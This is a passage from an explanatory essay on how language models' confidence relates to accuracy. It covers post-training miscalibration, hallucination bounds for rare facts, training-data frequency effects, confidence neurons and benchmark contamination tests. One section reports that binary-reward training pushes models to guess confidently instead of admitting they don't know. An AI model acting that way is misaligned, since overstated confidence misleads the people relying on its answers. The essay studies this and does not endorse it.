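An error of about 0.94 is possible only if the model gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. Overconfidence alone seems unlikely to cause this. Models, especially the Qwen ones, sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for only an answer. The researchers filtered out overlong responses to exclude such cases, but formatting problems may still have contributed to the error. Comparing the base models' direct answers with their chain-of-thought answers gives cleaner evidence, because the model is the same in both.

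Small base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were about as well calibrated as large ones. Across base models that answered directly, calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including Kadavath and colleagues', had found that calibration improved with model size. The loss argument would lead us to expect the newer result, because a weak model can still predict how its own answers will vary. This result also means that good calibration by meaning does not indicate knowledge or skill.

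### Why chain of thought disturbs calibration

A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start. It therefore can't adjust its first words to make that answer more or less likely, so the argument for calibration no longer applies.

Base models using chain of thought were underconfident. Suppose 60% of the chains sampled for a GSM8K problem reach the right answer, and the rest make mistakes that lead to different wrong answers. The most common answer is then correct, but its confidence is only 0.6. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

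To test the proposed cause more directly, the researchers trained a LoRA add-on to state the model's final answer immediately, giving each answer as often as the model itself does. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles. On GSM8K, calibration error tended to be larger when this was harder to learn.

That gives only fifteen data points, all from one model family and one problem set. Most of the points with high error came from chain-of-thought answers, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between answering directly and reasoning first. Better evidence comes from one exception, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), which had trouble predicting its own answers when it wrote full sentences and was also poorly calibrated in that style.

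### Why post-training disturbs calibration

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and that on questions like it the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. The loss used in pretraining is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning often uses a different score, such as one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A model that gives the first answer with frequency q then earns on average

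0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the training pushes the model to give the first answer 100% of the time. That answer is still right only 60% of the time, and the training has added no information about which answer is correct.

The same scoring discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing is always the better choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, for example, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

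A comparison of three related models suggests that the training objective affects calibration more than instruction tuning itself does. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained further on example responses with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, and a version that then received preference training, which rewards a model for favouring one response over another. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless report that instruction tuning in general systematically breaks calibration, whereas in the earlier abstract they attributed the problem to reinforcement learning.

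The conversational format may add to the problem. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer. But rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning can improve it, as Damani et al. (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

Some researchers try to use the base model to recover the calibration lost in post-training. *SupportCal* (2026) uses the base model's probabilities as a reference for correcting those of its post-trained descendant, because the base model is often better calibrated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base models to assign confidence to the answers of five post-trained Qwen3 models, but the results were poor compared with the post-trained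 models' own answer frequencies. One possible reason is that the loss argument concerns a model's distribution over its own answers, so a base model need not be calibrated when it judges another model's answers.

### Facts seen only once

A well-calibrated base model can still produce many false statements, and Kalai and Vempala argue that for some kinds of fact it must. They define calibration slightly differently, by comparing the probability that a model generates a statement with how often that statement appears in ordinary text. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule could predict.

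It starts from Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates how much of a distribution a sample has missed. In a sample of ten birthday statements, four might be about Einstein, four about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 2/10, or 20%.

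Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method becomes accurate in large samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a bound showing that an estimate from a million independent statements has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value.

Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that occur only once the *singleton rate*. If it is 20% for birthdays, about 20% of birthday questions drawn from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the training data lack. The model has no way to pick out the right date for them, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. With s for the singleton rate, E for the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question and N for the number of training examples, their theorem puts the error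 rate, with 99% probability, at no less than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 0.2, E = 364 and a billion training examples, this comes to 18.9% minus δ. Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to responses it rates above a certain threshold and the share of those responses in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the slope of the loss when one scales those probabilities up or down, so training should make it small for the same reason that it removes gaps between confidence and accuracy. However, a small δ is a weak condition, because it involves only one threshold and even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

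The number of people who appear once in the training data matters because it indicates how many others are missing from it. The model may have memorized the birthdays of the people who appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

These errors are also consistent with calibration, in the sense of confidence matching accuracy. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the ideal base model gives each date a probability of 1/365. Any date it generates is almost certainly wrong, even though it assigned that date the correct probability. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Comparing the replies would have revealed the model's uncertainty, which no single reply indicated.

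Lookup does as well as any other method on questions about birthdays and similar facts. A table could return the stored date for everyone it contains and assign equal probability to every date for everyone else. It would be calibrated, with an error rate about as low as the theorem allows for a calibrated model. These questions can therefore test whether a model detects a missing entry, but they can't otherwise distinguish lookup from general uncertainty.

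Kalai and Vempala note that their argument doesn't extend to facts that appear many times in the training data, or to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, where a model could learn the rule. Errors on these facts need another explanation, such as a model that is too small or poorly suited to the task.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the predicted link in very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 film records, and the share of records that appeared only once was varied. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows a figure this far below 100% because miscalibration also rose.

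They then made models miscalibrated on purpose. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40% without reducing accuracy on direct questions. The effect depends on timing. In two GPT-2 models, repetition helped only at the start of training, where it cut false statements by 8–10%. Overconfidence in a few well-learned facts made the models' output more truthful but their calibration worse, so a low rate of false statements is not evidence of good calibration.

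Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They found that a model that produces any statements absent from its training data will very probably produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone will not fix this. But their proof, like Kalai and Vempala's, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption suits facts like birthdays, but not arithmetic or film plots, where what a model has learned can make one new statement more plausible than another. General uncertainty would require the ability to judge such differences in plausibility, which the assumption rules out.

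### Questions unlike the training data

The theorem connecting calibration with loss applies to one set of questions at a time, so a low loss on trivia implies calibration only on trivia. Training, however, lowers the average loss over all the training text. To apply the theorem to individual test sets, Nakkiran and colleagues assume in a footnote that a base model should also be locally loss-optimal on each one, which is plausible if questions of that kind make up a reasonably large part of the training data. Strictly, their theory implies calibration only on the training distribution, but they suggest that modern training data are so broad that models behave as if they had trained on the common test sets.

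The loss formula makes the reason for this condition clear. Let a kind of question g make up a share w_g of the training data, with confidence c_g and accuracy a_g. Consider an adjustment to the model's confidence on that kind alone. The slope of the total loss is then

w_g × (c_g − a_g)

For a common kind of question, even a moderate gap produces a noticeable slope, and training will tend to close the gap. If a kind of question makes up a millionth of the data, the slope is a million times smaller than if the model were trained on nothing else. If it never appears in the data, w_g is zero, so the slope is zero however large the gap is.

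In the base-9 example from the previous section, the lookup predictor had 80% confidence and 50% accuracy. Training would not penalize this gap if the data contained no base-9 sums. A model trained on such data might still be well calibrated on base-9 sums, for instance if whatever lowers its confidence on long or awkward base-10 sums also lowers it on sums in an unfamiliar base. But that depends on how the model generalizes, which the loss argument does not cover.

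Nakkiran and colleagues outline an extension of the theory in which a model is calibrated on each of several kinds of question, as well as on average. Such a model would stay calibrated under some changes in the mix of questions, like the one that made the student in the previous section overconfident. The extension covers only kinds of question that the model can recognize and that are common enough in training.

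All four test sets contain fairly ordinary trivia and mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common human misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the training distribution in the way their theory requires. Either good or poor calibration there would be consistent with the theory, which gives a sufficient condition for calibration but not a necessary one. Results on unfamiliar questions therefore can't support or refute the loss argument, but they are evidence about what base models have learned beyond what it guarantees.

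## How training-data frequency enters model probabilities

If a model's confidence is a stored frequency, its probabilities should follow the counts in its training data. Researchers can check this for models whose developers have published that data, such as the Pythia and OLMo families. The probabilities follow the counts to some extent on factual questions, but there is little sign that they do on translation and mathematics.

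### Counting phrases

Wang and colleagues measure distributional memorization by comparing a model's probabilities with counts of related question and answer phrases. They identify related phrases using a program that measures similarity of meaning.

Suppose "directed Fight Club" occurs 1,000 times in the training data, and 800 documents contain both that phrase and "David Fincher". A simple predictor built from these counts gives "David Fincher" a probability of 800/1,000 = 0.8. The language model also assigns a probability to "David Fincher" after a question asking who directed the film. Across questions, the rank correlation between the predictor's probabilities and the model's is 1 if they have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

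The researchers mainly tested Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, which contains about 207 billion tokens. The four tasks were trivia questions from TriviaQA, exam questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, grade-school mathematics from GSM8K, and translation between European languages. They found no long word sequences that appeared in both the tests and the Pile, so the models had probably not seen the test questions themselves.

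| Task | Rank correlation with counts | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Lower for three-word phrases, similar for five-word phrases | Falls |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Model's ranking moves further from the counts |
| Translation | Not significant | Model writes more phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |

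Even the TriviaQA rank correlation of 0.35 is modest, since it means the counts account for about 12% of the variation in the model's ranking (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Some of the rest may be noise in the counts, because a document can contain both phrases without saying that Fincher directed the film. The correlation also covers only the probabilities of correct answers, whereas calibration concerns all the model's answers, including wrong ones.

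The mathematics result is weak evidence about reasoning in general. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their results don't show how a capable model would solve them.

The models translated better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but the probabilities they gave particular phrases did not follow how often those phrases appeared there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned translation skills that carry over between languages. More training text on a subject can therefore improve a model's answers without determining the probabilities it gives them.

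Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions in two ways, one closer to the training data and one further from it. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 28.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 23.2% with the less familiar. On GSM8K, models scored slightly higher with the less familiar wording, by at most 1.6 percentage points. Each task had only one pair of prompts, so these differences could come from the particular wordings rather than from how familiar they were.

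Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia models through their training. They used a different count-based predictor, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and checks what came next there. On TriviaQA, almost 90% of these runs were five tokens or shorter, so this predictor mostly captures local word sequences. The models' probabilities grew closer to the predictor's at first, then the agreement levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after that peak, so learning to answer trivia questions involved more than learning which words tend to follow which. The models could still have been storing associations between more distant phrases, such as a film and its director, which Wang and colleagues' pair counts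 measure.

### Famous and obscure names

Another group of studies counts how often entities (particular people, places or things) appear in the training data. Early work, such as Kandpal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), examined whether models can recall facts about rarely mentioned entities. Later studies examine how frequency affects a model's probabilities and judgments.

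In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) generated ten sentences about each of a large set of entities, hid the entity's name, and measured the probability three models assigned to it. The rank correlation between this probability and the number of Google results for the name was 0.89 for BERT, 0.72 for BART and 0.90 for Qwen3. Google result counts were a good substitute for training-data counts, with correlations above 0.95 with the names' frequencies in four large text collections.

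These correlations are far higher than those for trivia answers, but less surprising. The "entities" range from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force". Names in the rarest group averaged 11.6 tokens, against 1.2 in the most common group. Longer phrases are rarer on the web and harder to guess word for word, so length alone may produce part of the correlation. Any sensible predictor would also give "the film" a higher probability than an obscure name.

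A better test keeps the fact the same and changes only how the question presents it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used relations that hold in both directions. OLMo2-13B accepted the statement that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but rejected the equivalent statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

He and colleagues repeated the test on thousands of facts from Wikidata, a public database. They counted names in Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo models. In the most extreme comparison, one name occurred at least 100,000 times and the other no more than 1,000 times. They asked yes-or-no questions with up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact, and counted the fact as recognized if the model said "yes" to any of them. The figures below are for the larger OLMo2-32B:

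| Relation | Famous name first | Obscure name first | Both famous, original order | Both famous, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 71% | 45% | 67% | 67% |
| Sibling of | 79% | 68% | 78% | 78% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 18% | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| Borders | 15% | 14% | 67% | 68% |

The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant for every relation except borders. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern, although their training data are not public. He and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because texts tend to make the famous entity the subject of the sentence, so a model that processes text from left to right has mostly been trained on the fact in that order.

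This is some of the clearest evidence that training-data frequency affects a model's judgments without justification. Whatever supports one of the statements supports the other equally, so someone judging them by the evidence would accept both or neither. A predictor that matches new sentences to stored ones would produce the observed difference.

However, the test used only true statements. A model that says "yes" more readily when a question opens with a famous name could produce the same results, regardless of how it stores facts. Asking about false siblings of famous people would help rule this out. The test also recorded only "yes" or "no", so it doesn't show how much the model's confidence differed between the two directions.

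### How likely was the answer anyway?

A model may give an answer a high probability because the question points to it, or because the answer is common everywhere. Tiwari and colleagues, whose "John Doe" example illustrated this problem earlier, separate the two with a ratio:

P(continuation | its own opening) / P(continuation)

The ratio's denominator is estimated by averaging the continuation's probability after 5,000 randomly chosen openings. The ratio is only 2.9 for "Saginaw Bay" after a passage ending "and is a tributary to", but 4,052 for "South Atlantic Sea Zone" in what looks like a fragment of computer code.

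As a check, they retrained a small GPT-2 model 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and measured how much less probable that passage became. This drop had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratio. They also examined passages that occur only once in the Pile. Around 40% of those that would usually count as memorized had continuations that were common in this sense.

A high ratio shows that the probability depends on the prompt, but not that the model has stored the answer. "156" is improbable after a random opening and probable after "13 × 12 =", whether the model has stored the product or computes it.

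Retraining without the text is a more direct test, and a second model can serve as a cheaper substitute. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare a model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text in question. For each token they compute

log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference)

In one example, the training data contain the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models assign a high probability to the word "is", so the difference between them is close to zero for that word. Only the model trained on the sentence assigns a high probability to the digits.

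Researchers tested how well this difference identified the tokens in Pythia models whose probability rose most when a text was included in training. It ranked such a token above another token 95% of the time. The model's confidence did so 48% of the time, no better than guessing. High confidence in a text alone is therefore not a sign that the model has memorized it.

Wang and colleagues' trivia correlation could have the same problem. A common answer such as "United States" occurs in the same documents as almost any question phrase, so its estimated probability is high for most questions. A language model would also assign it a fairly high probability in most contexts. Dividing each estimate by the answer's overall frequency would show how much of the correlation comes from common answers and how much from associations with particular questions.

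### Tracing answers to documents

Counts show what the training data contain but not which documents affected an answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) uses *influence functions* to estimate, without retraining the model, how much the log-probability of a given response would change if one document had been given more weight in training.

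The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved solving linear equations, finding the slope of a line between two points, and doing simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then ranked each of the documents by its influence on each response.

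The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they contained the answer to about 7% for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain these low rates, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the sample contained the result of at least one step of the calculation, but in less influential documents.

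The documents that influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions given to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for finding a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

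Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that mattered most for reasoning might instead be rare ones outside their sample, which covers only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant and the arithmetic was so simple that the model would hardly need rare documents to learn it. They also left out post-training data and the model's attention layers, which move information between words.

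The results suggest that these models do not answer simple mathematics questions by retrieving stored answers. They are weaker evidence about where the models' confidence comes from, because a model could learn the slope formula from hundreds of documents and still take its confidence from a stored success rate for slope questions, much as Aunt Bertha's table stores one figure for film and another for geography.

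### Neurons that adjust confidence

Researchers can change one component of a language model and see how the model's predictions change. A *neuron* is a unit that produces a number used by later parts of the model. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) fixed individual neurons in the last layer at their average value and measured the effect.

*Entropy neurons*, one of the two types studied, make the model more or less confident while hardly changing which token it ranks first. They increase the size of the model's internal signal in directions that barely affect any token's score. The model then rescales the whole signal to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between the tokens' scores. The effect resembles raising the temperature, except that the model controls it from one token to the next.

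One entropy neuron in GPT-2 is active on repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next word. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, the *entropy* (spread) of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

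Stolfo and colleagues found *token-frequency neurons* in GPT-2 and Pythia models. These neurons move predictions towards or away from the word frequencies in the training data. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, less confident predictions were closer to those frequencies. Increasing the activity of one of these neurons moved the predictions closer still and made them less confident. It did this by making common words less probable, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

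This fallback lets training-data frequency directly affect a model's probabilities, but it isn't evidence against general uncertainty. When a predictor has no information about the next word, overall word frequencies are the best available guess, so a model with general uncertainty should use them too. It matters more whether the model falls back on them at the right times, and the neuron in GPT-2 at least helped to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. However, these experiments concern the next token in ordinary text, and a model can adjust its confidence well there without doing so for answers to questions.

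### Recognizing a name

To be well calibrated on a question about a person it has never encountered, a model must detect that it lacks the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of such missing information in Google's Gemma 2 models. They called a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

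They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to something recognizable. Some components responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. The same components did this for all four kinds of entity. One responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan" or the real film, *12 Angry Men*.

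The researchers then changed these components in the smaller Gemma chat model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that component's direction from the model's weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" component also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, which limits how much they can retrieve about it.

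The effects were smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal signal, so they are better evidence of what the components can do than of how much the components matter in ordinary use.

A signal that works for both songs and cities is more general than a list of stored confidence figures, but a lookup predictor could still use it, since it too must detect when it has no entry for a name. Familiarity with a name also doesn't imply knowledge of the answer. A model might recognize David Fincher's name without having learned where he went to school. If its confidence depended only on the name, it would be overconfident about obscure facts about famous people.

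Ferrando and colleagues also found a component in an earlier Gemma chat model that is closer to uncertainty about the answer itself. It is active just before the model responds, and also when the model reads ordinary text about unknown or undisclosed information. Its activity distinguished wrong answers from right ones 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it has some resolution, but not much. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the model uses this component to set its confidence.

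### Removing memorized text

If facts, reasoning and recitation depend on different parts of a model, it should be possible to impair one without impairing the others. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

Their method uses *loss curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the model's weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large sample of text, curvature is high for directions that many different texts depend on and low for a direction that only one memorized passage depends on, because moving the weights that way leaves the loss on almost all other text unchanged. The researchers estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens and deleted the low-curvature parts of the weights in three layers.

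| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact. Its effect on factual recall was in between, and was largest for rarer facts, although the frequency ranking is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by only a few points. Common facts therefore seem to depend more on parts of the model that also process much other text.

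The mathematics result makes it harder to separate lookup from reasoning. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized weights that other tasks rarely use. Low curvature shows that few texts use a part of the model, but it does not show that the part stores memorized answers.

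### When confidence should follow the counts

More evidence should often make a reader more confident, so even if future work found a much stronger correlation between counts and probabilities, that wouldn't show that the model was looking up frequencies.

Take a question with two equally plausible answers, A and B. Each passage about it independently names the right answer with probability r. If a passages name A and b passages name B, the rules of probability give

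P(A) / P(B) = (r / (1 − r))^(a − b)

With r = 0.7, this gives:

| Passages naming A | Passages naming B | Share naming A | Justified confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.9998 |

A predictor that stores shares would give A a probability of 0.67 in both cases, while a careful reader would be nearly certain in the second. The reader's confidence would therefore correlate with the number of passages as a result of good reasoning. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that accuracy could rise with the counts either because the models memorize more or because more relevant data help them generalize.

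Repeating passages without adding evidence is one way to distinguish between the explanations. If the 30 passages in the second row were ten copies of the three in the first, the justified confidence would still be 0.70. Miao and Kearns's experiments with repeated training examples, described in the previous section, come close to this test. Repetition made their models overconfident, as we would expect if copies affected the models as new evidence would. But the models were small, and Miao and Kearns chose the repetition to disrupt calibration.

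Another approach is to compare questions that a model answers equally well but whose subjects differ in how often they appear in the training data. Suppose it gets 70% right on a set of questions about famous actors and 70% on a set about obscure chemists. If its average confidence is 85% on the actors and 55% on the chemists, its confidence depends on frequency beyond what its accuracy justifies. If its average confidence is about 70% on both, frequency affects confidence only so far as it affects accuracy. A simple correlation between counts and probabilities can't distinguish these cases, especially on TriviaQA, where accuracy also rises with the counts.

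The reversed statements used by He and colleagues apply the same idea to single facts, since the evidence for a fact is the same whichever way it is stated. If the test added false statements as a control and measured probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, it could show how much of a model's confidence comes from the familiar form of a sentence.

Merullo and colleagues' edit could also test where a model's confidence comes from. The edit leaves the model unable to retrieve many rare facts but keeps most of its reasoning intact. If confidence came from a separate store of success rates that survived the edit, it would stay high on the lost facts. If it depended on what the model could still retrieve, it should fall along with accuracy, most of all on the rarest facts.

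## Benchmark contamination and its effect on confidence

Questions from well-known benchmarks spread to forums, blog posts and teaching material, and from there into the training data of language models. A model that has memorized a leaked question and its answer can be confident and correct without its confidence reflecting general uncertainty. Leaks could therefore make a model look better calibrated than it would be on new questions. To check this, researchers have to identify the leaked questions and measure how the leak affected accuracy and confidence.

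### Searching the training data

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2024) describes how two developers did this. For PaLM, Google counted a test item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) also occurred in the training data. A 27-word question contains 20 such runs, so 14 matches would be enough. For Llama 2, Meta counted a token as contaminated if it was part of a run of more than ten tokens that also occurred in the training data, then sorted test items into four groups by their share of contaminated tokens.

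Both rules can flag a clean question because it shares a long stock phrase with unrelated text, and both can miss a simple paraphrase of a leaked question. They also tend not to distinguish questions that leaked alone from those that leaked with their answers. Outsiders can't apply either rule when a company keeps its model's training data secret, so researchers have looked for signs of contamination in the model's probabilities.

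### Why high confidence is not enough

A model can be unusually confident in an answer without having seen the question, so such confidence is not a reliable sign of contamination. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives an example. Asked for the next character in 17817817817817817, many models answer 8 with very high probability. This question is very unlikely to be in their training data, but the pattern is enough to determine the answer.

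The same problem arises with ordinary exam questions. Yax and colleagues tested an earlier method, CDD, which flags a question as contaminated when the model gives nearly the same answer every time. CDD flagged MMLU questions for a Qwen2.5 model whether or not the researchers had trained the model on them. Some of those flags may have been right, since MMLU was public before Qwen2.5 came out. But CDD in effect measures how often the model repeats an answer, and a model that knows the subject will also repeat its answer.

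LogProber tests for contamination by measuring how confidently a model predicts the wording of a question, rather than its answer. If a model has memorized a question, it can predict the rest with near certainty after the first few words, which few models can do for a question they have never seen. The method combines the log-probabilities of the question's tokens into a score and treats a score below 1 as a sign of contamination. In the first Llama model, seven famous puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, had an average score of −0.40, while seven newly written puzzles with the same structure averaged 2.64. After the researchers trained the model on the new puzzles and their answers, their average fell to −0.83.

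They then trained the model only to produce the answers. It solved the puzzles, but LogProber didn't flag them because their wording was still unfamiliar to the model. When they trained it only on the questions, LogProber flagged the puzzles but accuracy did not improve. A model can therefore memorize a question without its answer, or the reverse, and confidence in the answer alone does not show which of these has happened, if either.

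### Comparing a question with its paraphrase

Another way to allow for legitimate confidence is to compare a question with a reworded version that should be about equally hard. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, used a Llama 2 model to reword every question in a benchmark. The model under test answers both versions and then judges whether each answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "Yes". Let d be its confidence on the original minus its confidence on the reworded version. With d̄ for the average of d over n questions and s for its standard deviation, the test statistic is

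t = d̄ / (s / √n)

A large positive t means the model is more confident on the original wording than chance would explain. To check the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 and a Mistral model on the answers to 1,000 biology questions published after both models. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.00000006 for Llama and 0.0002 for Mistral. For questions left out of this training, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.75, so the test did not falsely detect contamination.

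They then tested ten open models on six popular benchmarks. In 24 of the 60 combinations, the model was significantly more confident on the original wording, where chance would produce about three. Nine of the ten models had at least two such results. Contamination is a likely cause, but rewording can also make a question clumsier, and some benchmarks are probably harder to reword than biology questions.

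A very small difference can also be statistically significant. With 400 questions, an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, t is 0.02 / (0.15 / 20) ≈ 2.7, which is clearly significant, yet a change of two percentage points in confidence would hardly affect calibration. Confidence should not depend on wording if accuracy is the same for both versions, and the method can show that it partly does. The size of d̄ is a better guide than the significance level to how much of the confidence depends on wording.

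### Adding examples to the prompt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a method called CoDeC that needs neither the training data nor a paraphrase. It measures how well the model predicts a test item x on its own, and then how well it predicts x when another item from the same dataset comes before it in the prompt:

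Δ(x) = average log-probability of x's tokens after another item − average log-probability of x's tokens alone

The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative.

Suppose the average log-probability of a GSM8K question is −2.1 alone and −1.9 after another GSM8K question. Then Δ is +0.2, because the extra example showed the model what such questions look like. If the model had trained on GSM8K, it would already have learned their style and vocabulary, and the extra text could interfere with its recall of the memorized wording. The average might then fall to −2.2, making Δ negative. If Δ were negative for 870 of 1,000 questions, the score would be 87%.

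The tests covered 13 models with known training data, including Pythia and OLMo models, and compared parts of that data with benchmarks, news and other texts published later. Nearly all the training datasets scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. A training dataset scored higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time. A simpler method, which uses only how well the model predicts the text, ranked them correctly 75.7% of the time.

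Part of this separation may come from the choice of datasets. The training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks with a uniform format, where one example is a good guide to the next. The unseen datasets with the highest scores were product reviews, a book of memoirs and news articles, which resemble ordinary training text. For a cleaner check, Zawalski and colleagues measured a dataset's score before and after training a model on it. They did this with four models, and the score rose above 90% every time.

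CoDeC can fail in unusual cases. A dataset of a thousand copies of one text gets a low contamination score even if the model trained on it, because each copy helps the model predict the next. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on everything, apparently because its post-training makes it tend to end any text and start a chat.

A high score from the method also doesn't prove that the model has seen the test questions. After a Pythia model was trained on some MMLU questions, the method gave it a high score on other MMLU questions that it had never seen. The method detects familiarity with a kind of question, and a lookup predictor could use that familiarity to find a stored success rate for that kind. But the method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the wording of the questions, so a high score is not evidence that the model is overconfident about its answers.

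When Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the level that suggests direct training on benchmarks. The largest models generally scored very low. For example, a Llama-Nemotron model with 253 billion parameters stayed below 20% on every benchmark, while one with 4 billion scored high on several. The researchers suggest that larger models rely less on memorized patterns, although these two models also differ in their training data.

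### How much leaked questions raise scores

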